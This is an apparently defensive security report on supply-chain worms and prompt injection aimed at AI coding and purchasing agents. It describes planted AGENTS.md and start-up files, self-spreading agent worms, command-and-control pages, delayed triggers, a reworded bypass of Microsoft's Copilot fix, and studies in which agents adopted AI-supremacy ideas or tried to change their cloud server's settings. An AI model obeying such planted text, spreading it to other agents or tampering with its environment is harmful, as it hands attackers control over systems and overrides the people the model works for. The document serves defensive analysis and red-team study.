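In six minutes on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker proposed a change from outside the project, and a misconfigured workflow ran the attacker's code with elevated permissions. The code left files in a cache that the release pipeline later reused. Once inside the pipeline, it obtained a temporary publishing credential, so the attacker could publish without stealing TanStack's npm tokens.

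*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) analyses the malware, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. The worm searched more than 100 file locations for credentials and used them to publish infected versions of its victims' other packages. It also changed Claude Code's settings so that the malware ran again at the start of every session. Claude Code runs such a command without the model choosing to, so a filter on the model's input would not detect it. Tenable, another security company, found that the worm searched developers' home directories for the configuration files of several coding assistants by name.

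Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack credits StepSecurity, Kurmi's company, with the discovery. TanStack's own monitoring raised no alarm, and the project acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not broken some tests. An operator therefore can't rely on a publisher to be the first to detect a compromised package.

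Estimates of the campaign's size depend on which waves they include. SC Media reports more than 170 packages in the first wave, with over 518 million downloads between them, a figure that reflects the packages' popularity rather than the number of infected machines. Hive Security counts 323 packages and 639 malicious versions in the 19 May wave alone.

Two victims have published accounts of the attack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports two affected employee devices and the theft of a limited amount of credential material from code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attacker reached user data or altered its software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the incident stayed within the company's GitHub environment. Both accounts describe stolen access, and neither reports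 an agent that began to pursue a different goal.

### Miasma and the waves after it

On 3 June, a related worm called Miasma published 57 malicious npm packages in more than 286 versions. It also spread through GitHub repositories, without using the npm registry. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how an attacker added start-up files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code to five repositories in 49 seconds, probably using a stolen access token. Copying one of these repositories was harmless, but opening the copy in one of those tools could start the malware.

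For three of the four tools, the added files ran a command directly. For Cursor, the attacker wrote a rule telling the agent to run the malware as part of setting up the project. This is prompt injection in an instruction file and, unlike the other three methods, it depends on the agent complying. SafeDep does not report how many agents complied.

A search for the start-up files found 123 affected repositories. SafeDep considers this a minimum, because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch. In a Microsoft repository, the attacker used a real contributor's stolen token and backdated the change to 2020 to hide it in a dormant branch. The malware again targeted credentials.

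Later attackers used the same method. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a successor that reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that in August someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a family of npm packages, and the worm then added files to every branch it could reach. A company that protects only its main branch would miss some of these changes.

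### TrapDoor and the file in the Downloads folder

TrapDoor, a campaign that appeared in late May, spread malicious packages and planted instruction files for Cursor and Claude Code in other people's repositories. Notebookcheck counts 384 malicious versions across npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. The packages posed as utilities for cryptocurrency and AI work and stole wallets, keys and access tokens. Socket, the security company that reported the campaign, took a median of five minutes and 27 seconds to detect a release. SOCRadar says public reports don't provide a definitive list of victims or establish the losses, so it is unclear how many agents loaded the planted files or obeyed them.

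The Downloads case involved a single customer's machine. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security firm Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file, disguised as engineering notes, in the Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package and send out session tokens. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. They could not determine where the file came from, but assume a browser saved it from a compromised website. They reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and with Claude Code, but TechRadar gives no success rate.

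This small case matters for purchasing because an agent that saves suppliers' attachments and later starts a session in the same folder could load an attachment as standing instructions. Supplier K would then be able to give the agent instructions without access to any repository.

None of these cases is adversarial drift as defined earlier. The attackers wanted credentials, and when they gave an agent instructions, it was to run malware. But someone who can plant a start-up file can just as easily plant a preference for a supplier, which wouldn't contact a suspicious server or break any tests. The quick detection of TanStack and TrapDoor therefore gives little reason to expect that such a preference would be caught quickly in a fleet of purchasing agents.

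Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a settings change that comes closer to drift. Two unrelated files made Claude Code send its requests to a third-party service instead of Anthropic. The researchers warn that such a service could also send back malicious instructions, although they did not observe this. In a fleet, whoever ran the service could influence every answer while the instruction file stayed intact.

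### A review procedure

The operator first lists every file that the program loads automatically. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra group these files by function into a useful checklist: files that execute commands, files that instruct the agent, files that connect it to tools or services, and extensions that add code. The list should come from a running agent. An operator can start one in an isolated environment, record every file it opens before its first task, and repeat this from each folder where agents work. The list should also include the home directory, because the worm looked there, and the download folders.

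The next step is to restrict who can change these files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend a policy that defines which agent-facing files a repository may contain, and they also recommend limiting the agents' access. In the purchasing fleet, agents should be able to read the instruction file but not write to it. Otherwise one hijacked agent could use the file to turn a supplier's text into an instruction for the other 399. The same protection should cover every branch that agents use, and a change should need approval from someone other than its author, so that a stolen token alone would not be enough to publish it.

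Then the operator pins each package and skill to an exact version and a hash. The hash is a short value computed from the contents, so the installer can reject a file that differs by a single character, even if its version number is unchanged. Each package's dependencies have to be pinned too. In the TanStack attack, the malicious versions added a dependency that pointed to the attacker's code. Tool descriptions from outside servers also need pinning, since they enter the agents' context too.

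Automatic updates defeat these checks. anywhere-agents, a tool for sharing one AGENTS.md file, skills and settings across projects, offers an installation method that fetches the latest version on every run. This is convenient for one developer, but in a fleet it would let the upstream maintainer, or anyone who took over the maintainer's account, insert instructions directly into every agent's context.

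Pinned versions still need updating, and many companies now wait before they accept a new release. StepSecurity's product, for instance, can hold new npm releases for ten days. OpenAI was introducing a minimum release age when the TanStack attack came, and says the setting would have prevented the download on the two affected devices, which did not have the setting yet. Security scanners found the malicious TanStack and TrapDoor releases within minutes, so even a one-day delay would have avoided most of them. A delay also holds back fixes for urgent vulnerabilities, so the operator needs a way to approve those releases by hand.

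A waiting period does nothing about malware that nobody has noticed. The package named in the Downloads file was about two years old.

The operator reviews a change to an instruction file like a change to code, comparing the old and new versions line by line. SafeDep warns that most review workflows ignore the folders where coding assistants keep their settings. Tenable advises treating an AI scanner's refusal to analyse a file as suspicious rather than as a clean result.

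For the purchasing fleet, a reviewer also has to ask who would gain from a change. An instruction to prefer suppliers with a certain certificate can look like ordinary policy to a reviewer who doesn't know that only Supplier K holds it. It helps to run the same 200 past purchasing tasks with the old file and the new one, and to read every case where the choice of supplier changed.

### Releasing to 20 agents first

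An update that passes review should still go to a few agents before the rest. If the company releases a poisoned update to 20 of its 400 agents and detects the attack there, it has reached only 5% of the fleet. This works only if the company can serve two versions at once, so a single file that all the agents load has to become two files.

How long to wait depends on how visible the poison is. Suppose it makes an agent do something plainly wrong in 1 in 100 tasks. After the 20 agents have done 100 tasks between them, the chance that at least one task has gone wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 tasks, it is about 95%. These figures assume the tasks are independent and someone recognises the error.

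A shift in preference takes longer to detect because no single order is wrong. Suppose K normally wins 10% of orders and the poisoned file raises this to 15%. If the 20 agents place 200 orders a day, they will send K about 30 orders instead of 20. A second group of 20 agents, still using the old file, is a fair comparison because price changes affect both groups. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about one day in ten. After five days the expected gap is 50 orders, which chance would almost never produce. A one-day trial would therefore often miss a shift that a one-week trial would catch.

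It is also better to pick a group that covers every kind of purchase than to pick one at random. If only 30 of the 400 agents buy fasteners, a random group of 20 has about a one-in-five chance of including none of them, and a poisoned line about fasteners would then go unnoticed.

The 5% figure covers changes in agents' behaviour, but not the damage an attacker can do with stolen credentials. If the first 20 agents use the same password for the memory store as the rest of the fleet, malware on one machine can give the attacker access to the memory that all 400 agents read. The first group should have its own credentials, with as little access as its tasks allow.

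### Why a delayed trigger gets through

Staged release catches a bad update only if it misbehaves during the trial. Suppose a poisoned line takes effect only on 1 March. The company gives it to 20 of its 400 agents in early February, sees nothing unusual for a week, and releases it to the rest. On 1 March the attack reaches all 400 agents at once, instead of only the 20 in the trial. A trigger can also be a condition that the trial agents rarely meet, such as an order above a certain value.

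A reviewer can see the trigger in an instruction file, and can reject the change if it includes a date or threshold without a business reason. The trigger is much harder to spot in code. The operator can rerun the first group's tasks in an isolated copy with the clock moved forward, which catches simple date triggers but not conditions nobody thought to test.

Some triggers are outside the update. TrapDoor's PyPI packages downloaded their malicious code from a web page the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change the code without publishing a new version. The package's hash would stay the same, and neither pinning nor the staged release would catch the change. To stop this, the operator has to limit which addresses the agents' machines can contact. After full release, it also makes sense to keep comparing the fleet with a small group of agents left on the previous version.

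### What a signature on a package proves

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular private key signed a file's exact contents. It exposes later tampering, for example by someone who controls a download server. Build provenance adds a signed record of which pipeline built the package and from which repository, so an operator can reject a package that an impostor built on their own computer.

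The malicious TanStack packages passed both kinds of check. They carried valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. According to Kurmi, they came from the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. The provenance correctly identified TanStack's pipeline but could not show that an attacker was using it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* adds that the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow, so an operator who inspected that file would have found nothing wrong.

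A signature is also only as trustworthy as its key is secure. The affected repositories at OpenAI held signing certificates for its applications. The company found no sign of misuse but replaced the certificates because a thief could have used them to sign a fake application.

Signing a company's own instruction file has the same limits as signing memory entries. The signature check detects an edit somebody makes to the file on a server, but it doesn't detect a line favouring Supplier K if a maintainer approved it.

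Comparing the contents of two releases can reveal malicious changes even when the signature is valid. In one TanStack package that Kurmi examined, the malicious version was 3.7 times the size of a clean one and contained a 2.3 MB file outside the folders that the package's file list allowed. An operator could have rejected the malicious version for either reason without knowing about the worm.

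## Estimating how far an attack spreads from agent to agent

An attacker who can't change the shared instruction file may still reach one of the 400 purchasing agents, for example by placing text in a quotation from Supplier K. To reach the other 399, that text has to spread through the messages the agents already send one another.

An attacker's text will keep spreading only if three conditions hold. The agent has to still have the text after the program wipes its context, the text has to change what the agent does, and the agent has to pass it on in a form that works on the next reader. If an agent saves the text and acts on it but never passes it on, the attacker has gained only one agent. If the agent forwards the text without saving it, the text can still move along a chain, but it affects each agent for only one session.

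Two attacks from 2024 showed that text could spread from one language model to another. Morris II spread through email assistants, which retrieved a poisoned email and reproduced its instructions in the emails they wrote. Prompt Infection spread instructions among models working together. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that these early attacks relied on shared memory that stores incoming text word for word, so the software did the copying and nobody had to persuade an agent. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that Morris II never gained lasting control of an agent and stopped working once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

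### Whether the text persists

Zhang and colleagues built a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running for long periods with access to a shell, files and messaging services. At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads the files AGENTS.md and SOUL.md into the system prompt. SOUL.md describes the agent's character and aims. By default, the agent can edit both files.

In the tests, a compromised agent greeted a new one and asked it to add set-up steps to its AGENTS.md. If the new agent complied, it added a command to run at the start of every session and a rule to send the same request to other agents in the chat. The request arrived as a web page, as a skill to install or as text in a message. Zhang and colleagues combined these three routes with three payloads and five models and ran 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as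 a success only if the agent stored the text, ran the command after a restart and passed the text on. 63% of trials succeeded.

| Model | Stored the text | Ran the command | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

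Kimi-K2.5 often stored the text and then refused to run the command, but it passed the text on more often than it ran the command. An operator who looks only for harmful commands would miss agents that refuse the command but still compromise others by passing the text on.

The skill route succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for messages and 51% for web pages. In all 90 runs of a separate test, the text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts, and no agent removed it unprompted.

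Whether an attack spreads depends heavily on which file the attacker's text ends up in. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a chain of meetings in which a compromised agent talked to a fresh one for ten turns each. The program then wiped both contexts, and any newly compromised agent went on to meet the next fresh one. Agents that carried the text in SOUL.md compromised the other agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that carried it in some other file. The rate was lower mostly because the agent overlooked the other file when it started up and never raised the subject.

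In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) found that agents complied more with text loaded into the user prompt, where task requests usually go, than with text in the system prompt. This seems to conflict with the result for SOUL.md, which is in the system prompt, but the files that did badly in the chain were ones the program didn't load automatically. Defenders should therefore look for any file that an agent can edit and the program later loads automatically. Zha and Wang found 31 such places in three agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still working on fixes.

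Task lists that the program loads on a schedule were the riskiest. A poisoned task list prompts the agent to act again without any new message from the attacker. In Zha and Wang's tests, the poisoned text spread through three agents in this way, including across different frameworks, with no human action after the first message. Zha and Wang mostly report results as check marks without trial counts, so their tests show that this can happen but not how often.

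### Whether the text survives the journey

Zhang and colleagues also let the worm run for up to five hops, with ten chains for each combination of route and payload. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through messages. A skill or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it, but a message passes through a language model each time. This weakened the wording, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. The paper's default model, Minimax-M2.5, is the most compliant of the five, so chains in a more resistant fleet would probably be shorter.

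A text can also keep spreading after it stops serving the attacker's goal. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a language model to rewrite candidate texts over many generations, keeping those that spread best, and then ran some for ten hops. One text began by promoting American dominance, but several hops later agents were passing on a document about how much they depended on Linux. It spread about as well as before, though an attacker who cared about the original message would have gained nothing.

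Similarly, a preference for Supplier K might turn into general advice to choose dependable suppliers. The more successful texts avoided this by including an instruction for each recipient to copy them word for word. Exact copies are easier to find, because investigators can search for a specific phrase.

In a second setting, six agents worked on a shared software project, and Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one of them an idea to spread. That agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as compromised if its memory file contained a clear argument for the idea at the end of the run. Benign ideas, such as caring about whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model adopted the idea that AI systems should dominate humans, while those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.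 In one of 20 runs with Gemini, the agents abandoned their coding and tried to change the settings of the cloud server they ran on.

The results for harmful ideas may not reassure the purchasing company much, because a preference for a supplier looks more like an interest in whales than a plan for AI supremacy. An agent has little reason to refuse it on moral grounds. This is a guess from the pattern of results, since none of these studies tested a commercial preference.

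A model's resistance to one kind of text also does little to predict its resistance to another. GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain of meetings, texts that asked for a concrete action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, compromised it about as easily as they did Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread these texts even when Papadopoulos and colleagues put them directly into its SOUL.md. The researchers had tuned the texts to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the ranking might change with texts tuned to other models. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

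### Requests from a trusted colleague

Agents sometimes accept requests from other agents that they would refuse from an outsider. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* describes demonstrations by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7 and others. One agent reads content containing a hostile instruction and passes the instruction to the next agent as an ordinary task. The second agent carries it out because it comes from inside the system, which might have rejected the same request from the attacker. In some cases this let the attacker reach internal services that were closed to outsiders.

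Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines it as entering through one communication protocol and using the trust between protocols to gain abilities that only another protocol offers. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec thinks it is essentially a kind of prompt injection. A filter that checks only outside content would miss the second message, because an agent inside the company sent it.

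Some experimental evidence supports the role of trust. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their texts spread much less when agents believed they had joined a social network than when the system connected them directly to another agent. Some agents on the supposed network replied that they couldn't verify who was writing to them. Purchasing agents would normally assume that a message on the company's own channel came from a colleague, so they are closer to the directly connected agents, which were more vulnerable.

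An attacker can also use trust between agents to get around limits on what each agent may do. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, an agent that could only handle files and send messages got an agent with shell access to carry out the attacker's actions. Suppose the company lets some agents only read quotations and others approve payments. An attacker could compromise an agent that reads quotations and have it ask one that approves payments for help. The second agent therefore has to check requests from other agents as strictly as requests from suppliers.

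### Documents that infect other documents

Text can also spread through the files an assistant produces. iTnews reports that Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, built a worm that targets Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. He hid instructions in a document as small white text on a white background. A person can't see them, but Copilot strips the formatting and passes the words to the model. When someone drafted a report from that document, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the new file.

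The new file could then infect later drafts, even after someone had deleted the original. Copilot could also find a poisoned file by itself while searching a user's OneDrive. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes this as prompt injection upgraded to a full self-replicating worm.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. In early April, Microsoft released a new editing feature that blocked his original wording, but a reworded version worked. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and Måløy got past that fix by the next day, using GPT-5.6. He published his findings on 28 July without the exact wording. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the attack still worked then, 144 days after his first report.

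An operator who tests a fix should therefore try several new wordings as well as the one that prompted the fix. The press accounts give no success rates. Each step needs a person to draft something from an infected file, so the worm can spread only as fast as people do that work. Purchasing agents that automatically summarise quotations for one another would remove that delay, but nobody has measured how fast such a worm would spread.

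### Taking orders from one address

One of AgentWorm's payloads was a command to fetch instructions from a web address at the start of each session, rather than a fixed goal. An attacker who controls that page can edit it to redirect every compromised agent. The attacker could make the fleet favour Supplier K in March and Supplier L in April without sending another message or changing the memory store.

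Security teams call this command and control, and it is common in ordinary malware. The payload succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 69% for one that collected information about the agent's computer. Zhang and colleagues checked that individual agents fetched the page and followed its instructions, but they didn't redirect a whole group at once. A simultaneous change across 400 agents is therefore an inference, although it follows closely from the mechanism.

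An attack is harder to investigate when AGENTS.md contains only the address of the attacker's page, because the attacker may have changed the page by the time someone opens it. The operator therefore needs to keep a record of what the agents fetched. But if dozens of agents contact the same unfamiliar page as soon as they start, the pattern should stand out in the network logs, and blocking the page cuts them all off from it. Blocking doesn't stop agents that have already fetched the text from passing it on to others.

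Blocking the shell may not stop this channel, which Zhang and colleagues argue works without shell access. Restricting shell commands stopped it in their defence test, but only because the test version used a command-line tool to fetch the page. An agent with a browser could probably still reach the page, so the operator also needs the limit on outside addresses that would stop TrapDoor's downloads.

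### Calculating the reproduction number

In the simplest model, the reproduction number (how many further agents each compromised agent compromises on average) is

R = contacts × transmission probability.

Contacts are the other agents that a compromised agent interacts with before someone cleans it up. The transmission probability is the chance that one such interaction compromises the other agent.

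Suppose the probability is 0.55 and each compromised agent meets 1.5 others on average. Then R = 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.825. The first agent compromises 0.825 others on average, those compromise 0.825² ≈ 0.68 more, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 1 / 0.175 ≈ 5.7.

The attack therefore reaches about 5.7 agents on average, including the first, and then dies out.

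If each compromised agent meets three others instead, R = 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 and the attack grows. It compromises an average of 1.65 more agents in the first round, 2.7 in the second and 4.5 in the third. After ten rounds, the formula gives a total of about 378 compromised agents. In a fleet of 400, the real number would be lower because many of the later meetings would be with agents already compromised.

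The probability in this example matches the success rate that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for agents carrying the text in SOUL.md, but the numbers of contacts are invented. An operator can count real contacts in the fleet's message logs.

An attack dies out when R is below 1. At a probability of 0.55, that means each compromised agent must meet fewer than about 1.8 others on average. If the agents need more contacts than that to do their work, the operator has to lower the probability instead. With three contacts, it has to be below one in three.

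Outbreaks with the same R can differ widely by chance. Zhang and colleagues write that any R above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, but this is true only once enough agents are compromised. If every agent has exactly three contacts and each meeting is independent, about 15% of outbreaks that start from one agent will die out even at R = 1.65, so one harmless incident doesn't show that R is below 1. If half of the agents have one contact and half have two, R is 0.825 and the average outbreak reaches 5.7 agents, but about a third never get past the first agent and a few become much larger than average.

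### Why a real fleet departs from the formula

The formula assumes that all agents have similar contacts. Suppose the 400 agents work in eight teams, each with one coordinator and 49 buyers. Buyers message only their coordinator, and coordinators message only their own buyers. The average agent then has 1.96 contacts, so at a probability of 0.55 the formula gives R ≈ 1.08 and predicts growth without limit. But the attack cannot leave the team where it started. If it starts with a buyer, it reaches the coordinator 55% of the time, and the coordinator then compromises about 26 of the other 48 buyers. The attack therefore usually compromises either one agent or more than half the team.

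It makes sense to protect the coordinators first, because much depends on them, which a single average for the fleet would hide. The coding-team experiment is consistent with this. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first agent talk to only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea on to the rest, few agents adopted it.

Operators will underestimate the risk from repeated contact if they measure only one attempt, and overestimate it if they treat repeated attempts as independent. If an agent can try three times with the same colleague and each attempt has an independent 55% chance of success, its overall chance is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. But repeated attempts aren't independent, because some agents consistently refuse. In the AgentWorm tests, the first attempt against Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 22% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded about 53%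 of the time, but the measured rate after up to three attempts was 40%.

The probability also changes from one hop to the next because the text changes. It may fall as the wording weakens, or rise if a version appears that spreads better. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw some evidence of this kind of adaptation in longer runs. The attacker's goal can fade while the text keeps spreading, so the operator needs to know both how many agents pass the text on and how many still act on the goal.

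The formula also covers only spread by contact. If one agent writes the text to the shared memory store, agents it has never messaged can retrieve it. The package worms described earlier used stolen publishing credentials, so their spread depended on who installed the packages rather than on how many agents agreed to pass something on.

To measure the probability, an operator can build an isolated copy of part of the fleet and plant a harmless, traceable request that asks each reader to save it and pass it on. The copied agents should have their normal instruction files and tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that busy agents spread such text less, because they worked on their tasks and didn't pass it on, while agents with an empty SOUL.md spread it more. A test on idle agents could therefore exaggerate the risk.

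The test should run for at least three hops, with a fresh context at each, and should record whether a failure came from the sender or the receiver. It also needs enough trials, because even if none of 20 meetings transmits the request, the true probability could be as high as 14%. At that probability, an agent with three contacts would compromise an average of 0.42 others (R = 0.42), but a coordinator with 49 contacts would compromise almost seven.

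### Sandboxes, warnings and restricted reads

The most effective defence against AgentWorm was OpenClaw's existing sandbox setting, which runs an agent's tools in a temporary container, so any change to AGENTS.md disappears when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the attack failed in every trial across four models. Zhang and colleagues ran only five trials per model for each combination, but the result follows from the sandbox's design and doesn't depend on the model making a good decision.

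Restricting shell commands worked less well. None of the payloads ran, but agents still stored the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Success required all three steps, so these trials counted as failed attacks even though the worm would have kept spreading.

The sandbox test covered an agent's own instruction files. Purchasing agents also have to save notes that outlast a session, so the company would need to let those notes out of the container, and poisoned notes could leave the same way. The sandbox therefore protects the instruction files but probably does little to protect a shared memory store.

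Few people seem to use it. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub. Of the 82 they could parse, none turned on the sandbox and three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't help when the worm arrives in a message the agent is supposed to read. Only 14 of the collected files came from active deployments, and companies that take security seriously may be less likely to publish their settings, so we can't tell from the survey how most fleets run.

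Written warnings gave conflicting results. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to SOUL.md that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse requests to do something and pass the request on. This stopped their action texts completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded the compromised agent to clean its own file. The researchers also tried more than 150 texts over 15 generations to get past the warning, but none spread beyond one hop. They ran that search only against Claude Haiku 4.5.

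Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of written rules that OpenClaw users had already published. Rules urging general caution reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and rules telling agents to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. The strictest rules, which barred agents from changing their own files on the basis of messages, web pages or skills, reduced it to 37%. In the failures the researchers inspected, the agent had read the rule and the attacker's text in the same file, given them equal authority and followed whichever was more specific.

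The two studies used different models and texts, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. One plausible reason is that the short warning described what every one of those texts had to do, which was ask for its own replication. The published rules were about where a request came from, which an agent often can't tell. Neither study tested the short warning against AgentWorm. The warning is easy to add, so it's worth using, but an operator shouldn't count on it to stop an attack that arrives in a skill. It would also give little protection against biases that spread without explicit instructions.

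Zha and Wang propose a stricter rule that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. The program labels any file that untrusted content may have influenced, and refuses to load it while the agent can still take risky actions. If the agent must read outside content, the program stops it from sending messages, running commands or writing to trusted memory. They prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules, provided the program catches every such read and nothing loses its label by mistake.

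This blocked every attack in their tests, and they say it didn't disrupt legitimate work, although they give no measurements. It might be hard to apply to purchasing, because nearly every task starts with a supplier's page, and after reading it the agent couldn't message a colleague until an outside check had cleared it.

### How worried to be

Zhang and colleagues assume that every compromised agent meets five others in each round, which gives R = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. In their projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents, at least 95% end up compromised if operators clean 5% of the compromised agents in each round. If operators clean half in each round, between 37% and 58% stay compromised.

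Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. An effective text takes a lot of work to develop and may fail on a different model. Attackers often have easier options, such as taking over the machine that all the agents run on. A short warning also stopped the texts tested in the study.

They also looked for worms in real use, in 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one large spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts in which about 400 authors tried to spread something like a worm. In the most prominent case, seven synchronized accounts posted most of the messages. A few other agents followed the instructions in the posts, but activity died down soon after the seven stopped. One campaign, for a mock religion called Crustafarianism, continued slightly longer, possibly because people had become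 interested in it.

The search covered public posts up to 18 March 2026 but no private company channels. It relied partly on keywords, so it could have missed subtler attempts. Still, it is the only evidence here from agents outside a laboratory, and its results don't look like an outbreak with an R of 4.

The projection is the weakest part of the case for alarm. Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates but not the five contacts, and they assume that any agent can meet any other. They acknowledge that real channels are busier, that people might notice the requests, and that actual spread would be slower than in their tests. Their measurements of what happens when one agent approaches another are much more reliable, and nothing on Moltbook contradicts them.

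The argument that the risk is limited depends partly on conditions that may not hold in a purchasing fleet. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect worms to become more attractive to attackers as companies use more specialised agents, because passing a message from agent to agent may be the only way to reach one with special permissions. The purchasing company already has such specialisation if one group of agents reads quotations and another approves payments. But an attacker who can get a note into the shared memory store doesn't need a worm. It would be reasonable to start with the read-only instruction files recommended earlier, which remove the most reliable carrier in both studies, and then to put more effort into securing the shared store than the message channel.

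## Detecting gradual changes of objective across a fleet

A gradual attack may leave no telltale wording for investigators to search for, unlike a worm, which includes an instruction to pass it on. Suppose the 400 purchasing agents normally send 10% of their orders to Supplier K, and an attacker wants to raise that to 12%. Over a few months, he exposes the agents to ten small pieces of content, such as a review praising K's packaging, a product page with a lot of detail on spare parts, and a remark about a competitor's late delivery. All ten could be true, and none contains an instruction to the agents.

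As an invented example, if each item raises the odds of choosing K by 2% and the effects multiply, K's share rises from 10% to about 11.9%. The cause is hard to find because one item alone would raise the share only to about 10.2%, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance in 20,000 purchasing decisions.

Stored memories can combine in a similar way. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) shows that a check made when records are saved can admit ones that look harmless individually but do harm when a later search returns them together. *DriftGuard* lists two related attacks. MemCollusion assembles harmless fragments into a harmful combination, and MemMorph disguises malicious records as technical facts to influence which tools an agent picks.

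*DriftGuard* aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributed to a decision, instead of only flagging suspicious content. A simple way is to delete one memory, rerun the task and see whether the decision changes. But if several memories work jointly, deleting any one of them may change very little, and ten memories make 45 pairs to test.

### Judging steps one at a time

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of steps by agents with memory. The study, which the colleague describes in an article in Stuff, covered four types of attack that the researchers call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass an evaluation that checked each step separately, and became apparent only in later interactions.

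The risk also didn't always rise steadily. In some trajectories the agent's behaviour looked worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack developed. A tester who sees odd behaviour fade shouldn't assume the agent has recovered.

The article gives no detection rates and names no models, so it supports following an agent across sessions but doesn't show how many more attacks this would catch. Following one purchasing agent for a year might still miss the attack, because it might be visible only in how often the 400 agents as a group chose K.

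### A bias that passes along a chain

Agents can also pass on a preference without mentioning it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this with subliminal prompting, which uses text to bias a model towards an apparently unrelated concept. They told the first of six agents, in its system prompt, to favour a particular three-digit number. Favouring certain numbers makes a model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. They tried every three-digit number and kept the ones with the strongest effect.

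The first agent then wrote to the second about its number, the second wrote to the third, and so on. Afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times, and repeated the whole conversation 20 times for each number. They discarded conversations that mentioned the animal, which were under 1% of the total.

Conversations about random numbers also changed the agents' answers, so the table uses them as the baseline. It shows how many times more often agents named the lion after a conversation about a selected number than after one about a random number. All six agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

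| Position in the chain | Strongest number | Average of ten selected numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6× | 20.2× |
| 2 | 24.7× | 6.3× |
| 3 | 23.9× | 5.0× |
| 4 | 7.5× | 3.3× |
| 5 | 5.5× | 2.0× |
| 6 | 6.3× | 2.1× |

The bias weakened along the chain but was still present at the end. It remained statistically significant at the third agent for nearly all of the ten animals tested, but at the sixth agent for only three.

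These multiples make the effect sound larger than it is, because the untouched model almost never says "lion". The strongest number made the first agent say it about 1,386 times as often as the untouched model did. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the untouched model's rate must have been below 0.08%. The sixth agent said "lion" 9.4 times as often as the untouched model, but still in less than 1% of the agent's answers.

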